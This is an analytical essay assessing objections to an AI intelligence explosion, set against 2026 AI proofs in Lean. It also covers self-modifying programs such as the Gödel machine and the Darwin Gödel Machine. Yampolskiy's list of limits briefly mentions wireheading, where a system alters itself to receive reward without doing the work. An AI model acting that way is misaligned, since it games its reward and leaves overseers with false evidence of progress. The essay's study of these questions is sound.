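According to their theorem, no method can do this efficiently for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$, even if it makes random choices. A method is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every case is not efficient, since 300 yes-or-no facts already distinguish about 10⁹⁰ situations. The theorem assumes that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, cannot be solved efficiently. This assumption is unproved, but most computer scientists accept it.

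The proof shows that an efficient method for Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that theorists already know to be hard:

1. In the hard problem, somebody receives labelled examples and a guarantee that either a short program predicts every label, or no program of roughly that length does noticeably better than chance. They have to work out which. Theorists have shown this to be at least as hard as anything in NP.
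2. Give these examples to Ingenia as if they were human behaviour, treating each input as a situation and each label as what a person did.
3. If the program that Ingenia finds beats chance on new examples, a short program predicts the labels. If it doesn't, none does.
4. So if Ingenia's method were efficient, it would efficiently solve every problem in NP, contrary to the assumption.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects to the second step in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024), arguing that nothing justifies treating those examples as human behaviour. The hard cases may look like the output of a cipher, whereas real data on human behaviour are highly structured. The theorem rules out an efficient method that learns every distribution, but an efficient method could still learn the human one. Repairing the proof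 would require defining "human-like" exactly and allowing for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to pick up some patterns more readily than others.

Many problems are intractable in general but manageable in practice. For example, finding the shortest tour through a set of points is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet in 2006 researchers found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 points. The proof also doesn't rely on any fact about people, so much the same reasoning would show that nobody can train a program to tell cats from dogs.

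### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of these arguments because Penrose based his case on mathematical insight and because machines can check the results. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so exactly that a small program, the kernel, can verify every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts today's fuzzy, statistical AI models with this strictly literal checker. A model can guess at a proof because the kernel rejects any step that does not follow.

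Some of the year's work translated an existing human proof into Lean. Andrew Wiles published the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 129 pages, in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic produced a version that a computer could check. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, AI agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days with only occasional high-level guidance, proving about 30,300 smaller theorems.

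Anthropic then repeated the Fermat exercise with 1,000 agents and almost no human involvement, which took 28.7 hours. The Russian-language account *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how the agents organised themselves. Anthropic supplied 60 statements to prove, an outline of the classical approach and 47 lemmas from the earlier attempt, but no system for dividing up the work. Within ten minutes the lead agent had set up a shared database for assigning tasks and exchanging notes. When its helpers reported that 47 of the statements were too hard to prove in the time available, it postponed those and moved nearly all the agents to ten others. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. About 750 agents eventually split it into 2,418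 smaller tasks and finished it.

AI systems also solved mathematical problems that people had not. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a series of results that began in May, when an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and in October it released 706 results at once.

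The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that his zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is ½. The positions of these zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new partial result. Claude used 60 subordinate agents and tried 650 ideas that didn't work, and Scientific American said the people involved offered little more than encouragement. The mathematician James Maynard told the magazine that there was no route from those methods to a proof of the hypothesis.

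On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean's users and the maintainers of its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein reported the same result from separate checks. He also checked a shorter version, about 76,000 lines long, that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted five days after the original.

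Alpöge made a substantial contribution. According to his account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he chose the general approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. One difficulty was that an older argument for a related problem uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a root repeats, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

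### What the arguments predicted

Taken strictly, the Lucas–Penrose argument implies only that a consistent machine cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. It never implied that a program could not prove the Riemann hypothesis. A proof in Lean is a derivation in a formal system, and a machine that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually reach any Lean proof of the hypothesis. The 2026 results therefore do not change the strict argument's standing after Putnam's reply.

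But Penrose concluded more broadly that mathematical understanding relies on something no program has. If he were right, we would expect programs to fail at problems that need new ideas. The Riemann hypothesis was about the best available test of this. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, thought OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version mostly combined ideas that people had already toyed with. His first impression of the November proof was that it worked quite differently.

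Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That is probably a little too strong, given how much Alpöge contributed, and a defender of Penrose could say that the essential insight was Alpöge's. But Penrose's broader conclusion is now hard to defend, because Claude supplied important ideas, by Alpöge's account, and the August result came from a run in which people gave almost no mathematical help.

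The checking also illustrates Putnam's point. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false one. Those formal proofs rely on set theory. Mathematicians assume that set theory is consistent because nobody has found a contradiction in it, not because they can prove it without other assumptions, and a machine can make the same assumption for the same reason.

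Landgrebe and Smith's argument implies that no machine will have human-level general intelligence. The mathematical results weaken this argument but don't refute it. Claude does not emulate anybody's brain, so high-level intellectual work evidently doesn't require brain emulation, and it would be surprising if everything else did. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that proofs belong to what they call "logic systems", which, unlike complex systems, have strict rules and can be modeled mathematically. That reply is reasonable for checking a proof but much less convincing for finding one, since Claude had no strict rule for choosing which approaches to try. Still, success in mathematics might not carry over to messier tasks. Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding, and a proof in Lean doesn't rule this out.

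The affordance argument implies that no algorithm can find a new use for anything, and these results refute that prediction. Using theta lifts to stand in for multiplicity is a new use for an old tool, in much the same sense as cracking a coconut on an engine block. Alpöge had steered the work to that point, but the Fermat agents had no such guide when they decided which tasks deserved attention and how to divide them. Making those decisions looks a lot like picking out what is relevant. People chose the goals in both cases, so these results barely address whether programs could choose worthwhile goals for themselves. No proof could settle the claim that nothing matters to a program.

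Experiments can't refute the theorem that van Rooij and colleagues proved, but they can refute its application to real data. Ingenia's program only had to do slightly better than chance, and language models trained largely on human text already do far better than that in conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues call existing systems "decoys" that only appear humanlike, and might say that a model producing millions of lines of Lean in a few weeks is not behaving like a person. That is fair, but it limits what the theorem could show about an intelligence explosion, which requires ability, not resemblance to people. Developers can also train a model by rewarding proofs that a checker accepts, which the theorem doesn't cover because it is about learning from samples of human behaviour.

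None of this shows that Claude understands mathematics, but no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof either, as Maynard observes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's attempt at a readable account, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to grasp a proof, share it and gain insight from it. This seems right as a description of what mathematicians want, but the objection is about human understanding and gives no reason to doubt that a program found most of the proof. AI developers could likewise use a better training method without knowing why it works, although they would have no equivalent of Lean's kernel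 to confirm that it does.

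## Whether consciousness must be understood first

The objection that an intelligence explosion cannot start includes two claims about consciousness. The first is that a machine must be conscious to be intelligent, and the second is that people must understand human consciousness before they can build an intelligent machine. Either could be true without the other, since engineers might produce a conscious machine by accident, or they might have to study consciousness to build an intelligent machine without it.

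In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth separates intelligence from consciousness. He takes intelligence to be about what a system can do. He borrows his definition of consciousness from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. By that definition, a bat is probably conscious and a stone probably isn't.

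### Logan's argument from inner speech

The physicist Robert Logan thinks that machines cannot surpass human intelligence without being conscious, and that computers cannot be conscious. The argument in Logan's *Can Computers Become Conscious, an Essential Condition for the Singularity?* (2017) runs roughly as follows:

1. To be aware of your thoughts is to listen to your own silent speech.
2. Silent speech requires the ability to speak to others, which grows out of a desire to communicate.
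3. That desire depends on social needs and emotions, which only living things have.
4. A computer is not alive, so it has no emotions, no inner speech and no awareness of its thoughts.
5. An intelligence that is unaware of its own mental processes is too limited to compete with a human mind.

Logan concludes that anyone who wants an intelligence explosion would have to create a living creature from scratch, with the complexity and emotions of a human being. He doesn't think simulating a brain would be enough, because a simulation is not an organism and would lack the emotions that contribute to normal human reasoning. He presents this as a belief, not a proof, since people once "proved" that heavier-than-air flight was impossible.

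The weak point of Logan's argument is its account of language. Logan describes how our ancestors may have acquired language, which need not be the only way. He could not imagine how a computer would develop it, but models have since learned it from text, apparently without any desire to communicate. So either fluent language does not require consciousness, or computers can be conscious. Even if the models merely imitate language, as Logan could reply, the imitation is evidently good enough to write software and prove theorems.

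Logan also relies on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. This distinction weakens his argument. Logan identifies access consciousness with listening to inner speech, but Block defines it by what a system can do with information, so a machine could have it without experiencing anything. Many current models write out intermediate steps and use them to reach an answer, which serves much the same purpose as inner speech. Emotion may be similar. If it helps people reason by making some options feel wrong before they examine them, a program can do something comparable with a numerical score, as chess programs do when they drop unpromising moves early.

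### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, is a more serious challenge because it allows the machine to use language perfectly:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a rulebook written in English.
2. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which to him are meaningless shapes.
3. The rulebook tells him which shapes to write in response to which others. It never tells him what any of them mean.
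4. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering.
5. Searle has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, and he still understands no Chinese.
6. So running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Philosophers still argue about this.

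The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on who is right. Suppose the people outside the room use their notes to ask for a faster way to train AI systems, and the rulebook is good enough to produce one. Engineers who use the new method will get a better AI system, whether or not anything in the room understood the request. Searle assumes from the outset that the program performs well, so his argument cannot show that such performance is impossible.

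### Bishop's three problems

Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and leave people behind. The computer scientist Mark Bishop disagrees in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, where he argues that computers lack understanding, mathematical insight and consciousness. He bases the claim about understanding on the Chinese room, the claim about mathematical insight on Penrose's Gödel argument, and the claim about consciousness on his own argument, called Dancing with Pixies.

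The pixies argument is a reduction to absurdity. Suppose that a robot is conscious because of the program it runs. Over one minute, with one set of inputs, the program goes through a fixed series of states, say A, B, C, D. A rock also goes through a series of physical states as its atoms move. Somebody could pair the rock's first state with A, its second with B, and so on. Under that pairing, the rock has carried out the same run of the program. If the run made the robot conscious, it should make the rock conscious, and by the same reasoning every cup of tea would contain countless minds. Bishop finds this unacceptable and concludes that no program makes anything conscious.

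Chalmers, among others, has objected that a system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs, which the rock would not. Bishop doubts that inputs the robot never received could affect what it felt. Either way, the rock has no abilities. Nobody could use it to answer a question, because they would have to know what the program did before they could write down the pairing. The argument is therefore about experience, and a machine that fails Bishop's test for consciousness could still outperform people.

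Bishop nevertheless expects a permanent "humanity gap", in which a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the same system alone. *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga, 2020) gives an example from 2017, when gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars reached Earth. The automated software flagged a signal at only one of three detectors, and a glitch made it discard the signal at another. A scientist, Reed Essick, saved the discovery by going through the discarded data by hand.

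This is good evidence that a person could improve on that software, but the software's mistake was an overly strict rule for rejecting data, which programmers can change without making the software conscious. Of Bishop's three arguments, only Penrose's concerns what a machine can do, and it has serious problems. Even if there is a humanity gap, it would not prevent an intelligence explosion, because people could keep adding something useful while AI systems became far better at designing their successors.

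Bishop also doubts that a computer could form its own goals. That matters when he asks whether robots would set out to subjugate people, but much less for whether AI can improve, because AI companies already want better AI and can give their systems that goal.

### Judging intelligence by behaviour

Chalmers deals with objections like Searle's by stipulating that, for the purposes of the explosion argument, intelligence is entirely a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. The conclusion remains important even if this looks like winning by definition. Systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if nobody could tell whether they were "really" intelligent.

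Some people who are sure that machines will never be conscious still accept that they could be intelligent. Big Questions Online's *Will Machines Ever Become Human?* (2012) predicts that digital computers will almost certainly be intelligent one day but never conscious. It says people will therefore face a world full of "zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that act intelligently and feel nothing.

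The stipulation does not establish that such machines are possible. Perhaps people can solve hard problems only because they are conscious, in which case an unconscious machine would fail at them. A simple dilemma suggests that this would not stop engineers:

- If consciousness does no work in solving problems, a machine can solve them without it.
- If consciousness does some of the work, engineers can in principle build something that does the same work.

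The replacement might be conscious. Functionalists think mental states depend on the roles they play and not on what a system is made of, so they would consider a machine conscious if it reproduced the whole role of consciousness. Such a machine could design better AI just as well as an unconscious one.

### Where the dilemma can fail

The dilemma assumes that engineers can reproduce whatever consciousness does. Chalmers sees little reason to doubt this, but says it could be false if a nonphysical mind steers the brain, because such a mind may do something that no machine can copy. He thinks there is not much evidence for such a mind, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

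Seth argues that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial replacement for brain cells would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some neurons also fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals from their own metabolism, a problem silicon chips don't have. Seth suggests that some forms of intelligence might depend on such processes and never be adequately simulated.

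Seth offers this only as a possibility, and his case about consciousness is much stronger than his case about intelligence. He argues that a simulated brain might feel nothing, just as a simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet. But he accepts that a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour can count as intelligence, because intelligence is about doing. A reader discussing the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add, unlike a simulated hurricane, which doesn't get you wet. A design for a better AI system is like the calculator's answer, since it is equally useful wherever it came from.

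Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things, so engineers might be able to build them into machines. Seth's possibility would block an intelligence explosion only if AI research required the abilities that machines could not acquire. That is conceivable, but the complexity of neurons alone would not establish it.

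Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to physical structure. It assigns each system a number, Φ (phi), which measures how far the system's causal power over itself exceeds what its parts could do separately. In the version that *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes, an artificial system with enough integration could be conscious. But running the right program would not guarantee consciousness, because the same computation can run on machines with different wiring, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out. Two computers could therefore give identical answers even if only one was conscious.

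IIT implies that an ordinary computer can do anything a conscious system can. In a feed-forward system, signals travel from input to output and never loop back, so its Φ is zero and IIT counts it as unconscious. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a feed-forward system can implement any input-output function, so it could produce any behaviour that a conscious system with loops can. For example, an engineer could replace a network that loops for a hundred steps with a hundred copies in a row, each passing its results to the next. The output would be the same, but the copies would need a hundred times as much hardware.

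A computer doesn't need physical loops, because it can simulate them in software. IIT's supporters think ordinary digital computers have the wrong physical structure for consciousness, whatever software they run. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) describes a hypothetical world without conscious beings, where AI on digital computers performs any task at least as well as people do and everything happens "in the dark". IIT therefore gives reason to doubt that such machines would be conscious, but not that they would be intelligent.

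That leaves Seth's possibility as the more serious way to resist the dilemma. It would be more worrying if computers had failed at every kind of demanding intellectual work, but the mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to believe that such work in general depends on living tissue.

### Building without understanding

The other claim is that the builders of an intelligent machine must first understand consciousness. The science journalist John Horgan made a well-known case for it in "The Consciousness Conundrum", a 2008 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Horgan argued that neuroscientists were nowhere near explaining how the brain makes a mind. They had not worked out the "neural code", the rules by which the firing of neurons gives rise to perceptions, memories and decisions. He thought that without knowing this code, nobody could use faster computers to copy a mind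 or build its equal.

Horgan was right about how little was known, and much is still unknown. Seth writes that researchers still do not agree on the minimum conditions for consciousness, and his examples of nitric oxide and cell metabolism show how much a copy of the brain might have to include. But people may not need this knowledge to build intelligent machines. In a 1950 passage that Seth quotes, Turing said that consciousness is mysterious but that people need not solve its mysteries before asking whether machines can think.

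Evolution produced human intelligence and consciousness without understanding either, which is a counterexample to the claim that consciousness must be understood first. Chalmers acknowledges that opponents can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or an enormously complex history that people could never duplicate. These replies are reasons to doubt that people could repeat the process, but they don't show that understanding is required.

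Brain emulation would be another way to build a mind without a theory of how it works. Engineers could in principle copy a brain's structure and activity without knowing why that activity produces thought. Horgan's objection is strongest here, because they would have to know which details to copy. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of a small worm, but they could not predict the worm's behavior from the diagram alone. So emulation might not need an explanation of consciousness, but it would need a great deal of neuroscience.

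Today's AI models are the best counterexample, because people built them without fully understanding the numbers that training produced. Researchers have to study the finished model to find out how it works. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes several such discoveries. In one, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found patterns inside language models that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it doesn't. Directly changing these patterns changed how often the model made things up. The models had acquired this rough record of their own knowledge in training, and researchers found it only afterwards.

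Anthropic built Claude in this way, and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with its help while researchers still disagreed about what consciousness is. Builders therefore don't need to understand consciousness to make a system that can help with intellectual work of that difficulty. Someone could still argue that another ability does require this understanding, but they would need to name the ability and explain why training couldn't produce it.

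### A machine that represents itself

Even if builders can do without understanding, a system that keeps improving itself might need some understanding of itself. This is the main idea of a July 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who call the level of self-knowledge such a system would need the "introspection threshold".

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann took up the question of how a machine could build another machine at least as complicated as itself. He thought that machines below some critical size could make only simpler machines, while those above it could make equal or better ones. His design for a self-reproducing machine included a tape describing its working parts. The machine reads the tape as instructions for building a new set of parts, then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine.

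A short computer program can do something similar. This line of Python, a simplified version of an example in the paper, prints its own code exactly:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text inside the quotation marks works like von Neumann's tape. The final command uses that text as a template for the whole line and fills the gap in the template with the same text, including its quotation marks.

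A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 generalises the trick. For any computable operation on programs, some program carries out that operation on its own code. Zhang and colleagues apply this to an operation with three stages:

$$e' = M(V(f_T(e)))$$

Here $e$ is the program's own code. The simulator $f_T$ runs that code for at most $T$ steps, so the simulation always ends. The evaluator $V$ assesses the result, and $M$ uses that assessment to write modified code, $e'$. The new program can then do the same to itself, and so on.

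This establishes that such programs exist. The paper also contains a theorem that a certain kind of self-modification *requires* a self-description. It applies to a finite system that can write anything anywhere in its own code and keep this ability afterwards, under two assumptions:

- **Self-containment**: nobody supplies the system with its own code.
- **Directedness**: the system computes each change itself, so random mutations and edits by other people don't count.

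In the proof, the system makes an empty edit, one that changes nothing. The result must match its existing code symbol for symbol, so the system must be able to produce its entire code. It cannot store a literal copy of all of itself inside itself, because a part is shorter than the whole. It must therefore contain a description of its working parts and machinery that expands the description into the full code. The step from making an empty edit to producing the entire code is doubtful. A text editor can change a single letter in a file without reproducing the rest, so a system that edits itself in place may not need to produce all its code.

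Even if the proof is sound, an intelligence explosion does not need a system that meets both assumptions. An AI company can give its agents the code and weights of the model they run on. Zhang and colleagues recognise this exception, but say such a system would not be autonomous because it would depend on outside support. That is a reasonable use of "autonomous", but progress could still accelerate. Instead of editing themselves, the agents could also train a successor, as human researchers do.

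The wider claim, that systems below the threshold cannot sustain recursive self-improvement, is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues say that crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance either. They offer no new experiments, only a review of other people's studies, which they organise around four abilities:

- **Modelling itself.** Models have partial knowledge of what they can and cannot do.
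- **Simulating itself.** The evidence is mixed. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour, whereas Song and colleagues (2025), testing 21 models on grammatical judgements, found no such advantage.
- **Evaluating itself.** Models can give well-calibrated estimates of their confidence, but flawed reflection sometimes reinforces their mistakes.
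- **Modifying itself.** Improvement from self-criticism often levels off after a few rounds.

Zhang and colleagues call this "quasi-introspection" and find no evidence that current models have crossed the threshold. Their review is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it. A test would have to vary how well systems represent themselves and measure whether those with better self-representations keep improving for longer. The plateaus also have other possible explanations. Huang and colleagues (2024), whom the paper cites, found that models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. That could be because they can't reliably check answers, which is a different problem from lacking a description of themselves.

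None of this requires experience. Zhang and colleagues use "introspection" to mean an ability to compute things about oneself, and they take no position on whether a system with that ability would feel anything. The line of Python above contains enough information to reproduce itself completely, and hardly anyone would think it is conscious. A bat, which probably has experiences, cannot write out a description of its own brain.

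Self-modelling and consciousness could still be connected. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state, and one of the accounts of consciousness in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* treats self-modelling as overwhelming support for consciousness. If a view of this kind is right, a machine with a detailed enough model of itself might be conscious. Its builders would still not have needed a theory of consciousness, because a machine can use accurate information about how it works to find and fix its own faults.

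## Whether programs can design better programs

To start an intelligence explosion, people need enough programming skill to build the first machine, and that machine then needs enough to build a better one. Some people doubt that any machine could build a better one, because they feel that a designer cannot give a machine more ability than the designer has. Each generation would then be at best as capable as the last.

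People can write a program that is better at a task than they are. The people who wrote the first chess program to beat a world champion could not have beaten the champion themselves. They only needed to know how to make a computer search for winning moves and how to tell whether a new version played better.

### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann noticed that two opposite claims about machines that build machines both seem obvious. The first is that complexity falls with every generation. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the new machine as well as the means of building it. The second is that complexity can be maintained or even increase, as it appears to in living things, which reproduce without getting simpler and whose descendants have become far more complex over long periods.

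Von Neumann designed his self-reproducing machine, which copies its own instruction tape, to resolve this conflict. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he pointed out that a fixed machine can build something larger and more complex than itself, because the extra complexity comes from longer instructions. The tape can also describe an additional device for the machine to build each time it reproduces. A random change to the description of the machine would usually be fatal, but a change to the description of the additional device would not, and later generations would inherit it.

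Von Neumann couldn't calculate how large a machine must be to produce offspring as complex as itself, though he guessed that it needed millions of parts. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later formalized the idea and proved that in most cases offspring irreversibly lose some of their parent's capacity to reproduce, but that a threshold exists.

It is logically possible for a machine to build something more complex than itself, but someone or something has to design it by writing better instructions. A machine that writes its own instructions needs a way to tell whether a new version is an improvement. It could try to prove that the new version is better, or run it and see.

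### A machine that demands proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the first approach in detail. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its software has two parts. One deals with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and the machine's goal. A typical goal is to maximise

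$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward the machine receives at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present, $T$ is the end of its life, and $E$ averages over what the environment might do. The machine looks for a piece of code and a proof that running this code now would give a higher $u$ than leaving the software alone. Once it has both, it runs the code, which may replace everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

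"Leaving the software alone" includes continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose the machine can expect 100 more points if it never changes, and a proposed rewrite would bring 180. If the present software would soon find a different rewrite worth 250, 180 is not an improvement on leaving it alone, and the machine cannot validly prove that it is. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources, so it cannot get stuck with a small gain that blocks a larger one.

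The drawback is that the machine must ignore every change it cannot prove useful. Some useful changes have no proof from its axioms, and others have proofs too long for it to find. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong, because engineers almost never prove that a change will help. They try it, measure the result and keep it if the numbers improve.

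### Löb's theorem and Rice's theorem

The proofs get especially difficult when the new version will itself act on proofs. Suppose a machine acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and its proposed successor also relies on T but finds proofs faster. The successor will take an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. The machine could approve the successor if it could prove in T that every action T proves safe really is safe.

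A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. It holds that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that T already proves. The argument is short:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove S.
3. If T doesn't prove S, then adding "S is false" cannot cause a contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
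4. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent.
5. Since "S is false" contradicts T, T proves S.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". A machine using such a system to design its successor would have to prove in advance that each of the successor's actions was safe, so it would have little need for a faster successor.

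There are several ways around this obstacle. A machine can justify trusting a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own, but in the obvious version of this approach each generation is weaker than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two constructions that avoid this decline. In both, each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and none falls below a strength fixed at the start. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of reasoning so that the obstacle doesn't arise. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch some first results for such agents.

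Many useful rewrites also don't require this kind of trust. For example, a machine can prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as the old one without proving anything about the soundness of T.

Rice's theorem limits how reliably any procedure can recognise good programs. It says that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does and some programs have it while others don't. Playing chess well is one such property. For any program P, someone could write a second program that runs P and then, if P finishes, plays excellent chess. The second program plays chess well exactly when P finishes, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program plays chess well could be used to tell whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

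But the theorem rules out only a method that is right about every possible program. A self-improving system can consider only programs it can assess, or use a limited test, such as playing a hundred games with a time limit. Such a test always gives a result, but it doesn't guarantee how the program will do in the next game.

Proving things about programs that modify themselves may become more practical. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that such programs deserve another look because verification tools and language models have improved, and proposes that every modification should come with a proof. This no longer sounds far-fetched, given the millions of lines of formal proof that AI systems wrote in 2026. Proofs would be most useful for properties that people can state exactly, such as never writing to certain files, but nobody has yet stated exactly what it means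 for a program to do better AI research.

### Yampolskiy's list of limits

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collected these obstacles and many others. He distinguished three things a program might do to itself:

- **Self-modification** changes the code without improving it. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to avoid detection.
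- **Self-improvement** makes a program better at its task, usually by tuning it, and the gains soon shrink.
- **Recursive self-improvement** makes a program better at improving itself. In Yampolskiy's strict sense, the gains also keep getting larger.

His example of the second kind is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% faster. A second pass might add 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain, because the faster compiler still uses the same optimisations.

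In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively, and he considered even its possibility unproven. Besides Löb's and Rice's theorems, his reasons included these:

- Physics limits how much any computer can compute, and some problems are unsolvable however intelligent the solver is.
- Most changes help in some areas and hurt in others. It is unclear whether a program that gets better at chess and worse at poker has improved.
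- A system may be unable to test for intelligence greater than its own.
- If making a change later looks as good as making it now, a system could put it off forever.
- Small bugs that do no harm at first may build up over generations until something breaks.
- A system may alter itself to receive its reward without doing the work, which researchers call wireheading.
- As a system gets more complex, it may lose the ability to understand itself.

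Yampolskiy also gives an argument that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. Because the original program did the rewriting, it could solve the problem, which is a contradiction. The argument works only if "can solve" covers everything a program might eventually turn into, and in that sense a newborn baby can solve differential equations. An intelligence explosion depends on what systems can do at a given time and how quickly they do it, and both can change.

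Yampolskiy presents a related argument from Matt Mahoney, in which a program's complexity is the length of the shortest description that produces it. In a self-improving series, running the first program for *n* steps recreates the *n*th, so a description of the *n*th needs only the first program and the number *n*. The *n*th program therefore contains only about log *n* bits more information than the first, or about 20 bits after a million generations. This is correct for a system that receives no outside information, but a short program can still be very capable, and a system that tests its ideas on real problems gains outside information from each result.

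The list is a good case against a machine that improves forever with a guarantee at every step, but an intelligence explosion doesn't need endless improvement or guarantees. The practical worries about trade-offs, hidden bugs and wireheading are harder to dismiss, and they get worse when a system relies on tests.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025 researchers in Canada and Japan built a system that keeps the Gödel machine's freedom to rewrite itself but drops the proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model and some Python code that let the model run commands and edit files. The agent could change the Python code but not the model. Each round went as follows:

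1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favoured those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent had some chance.
2. The parent examined the records of its own attempts at test problems and proposed a new feature.
3. It added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The system tried the new agent on 10 programming problems, and on more if it did well.
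5. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

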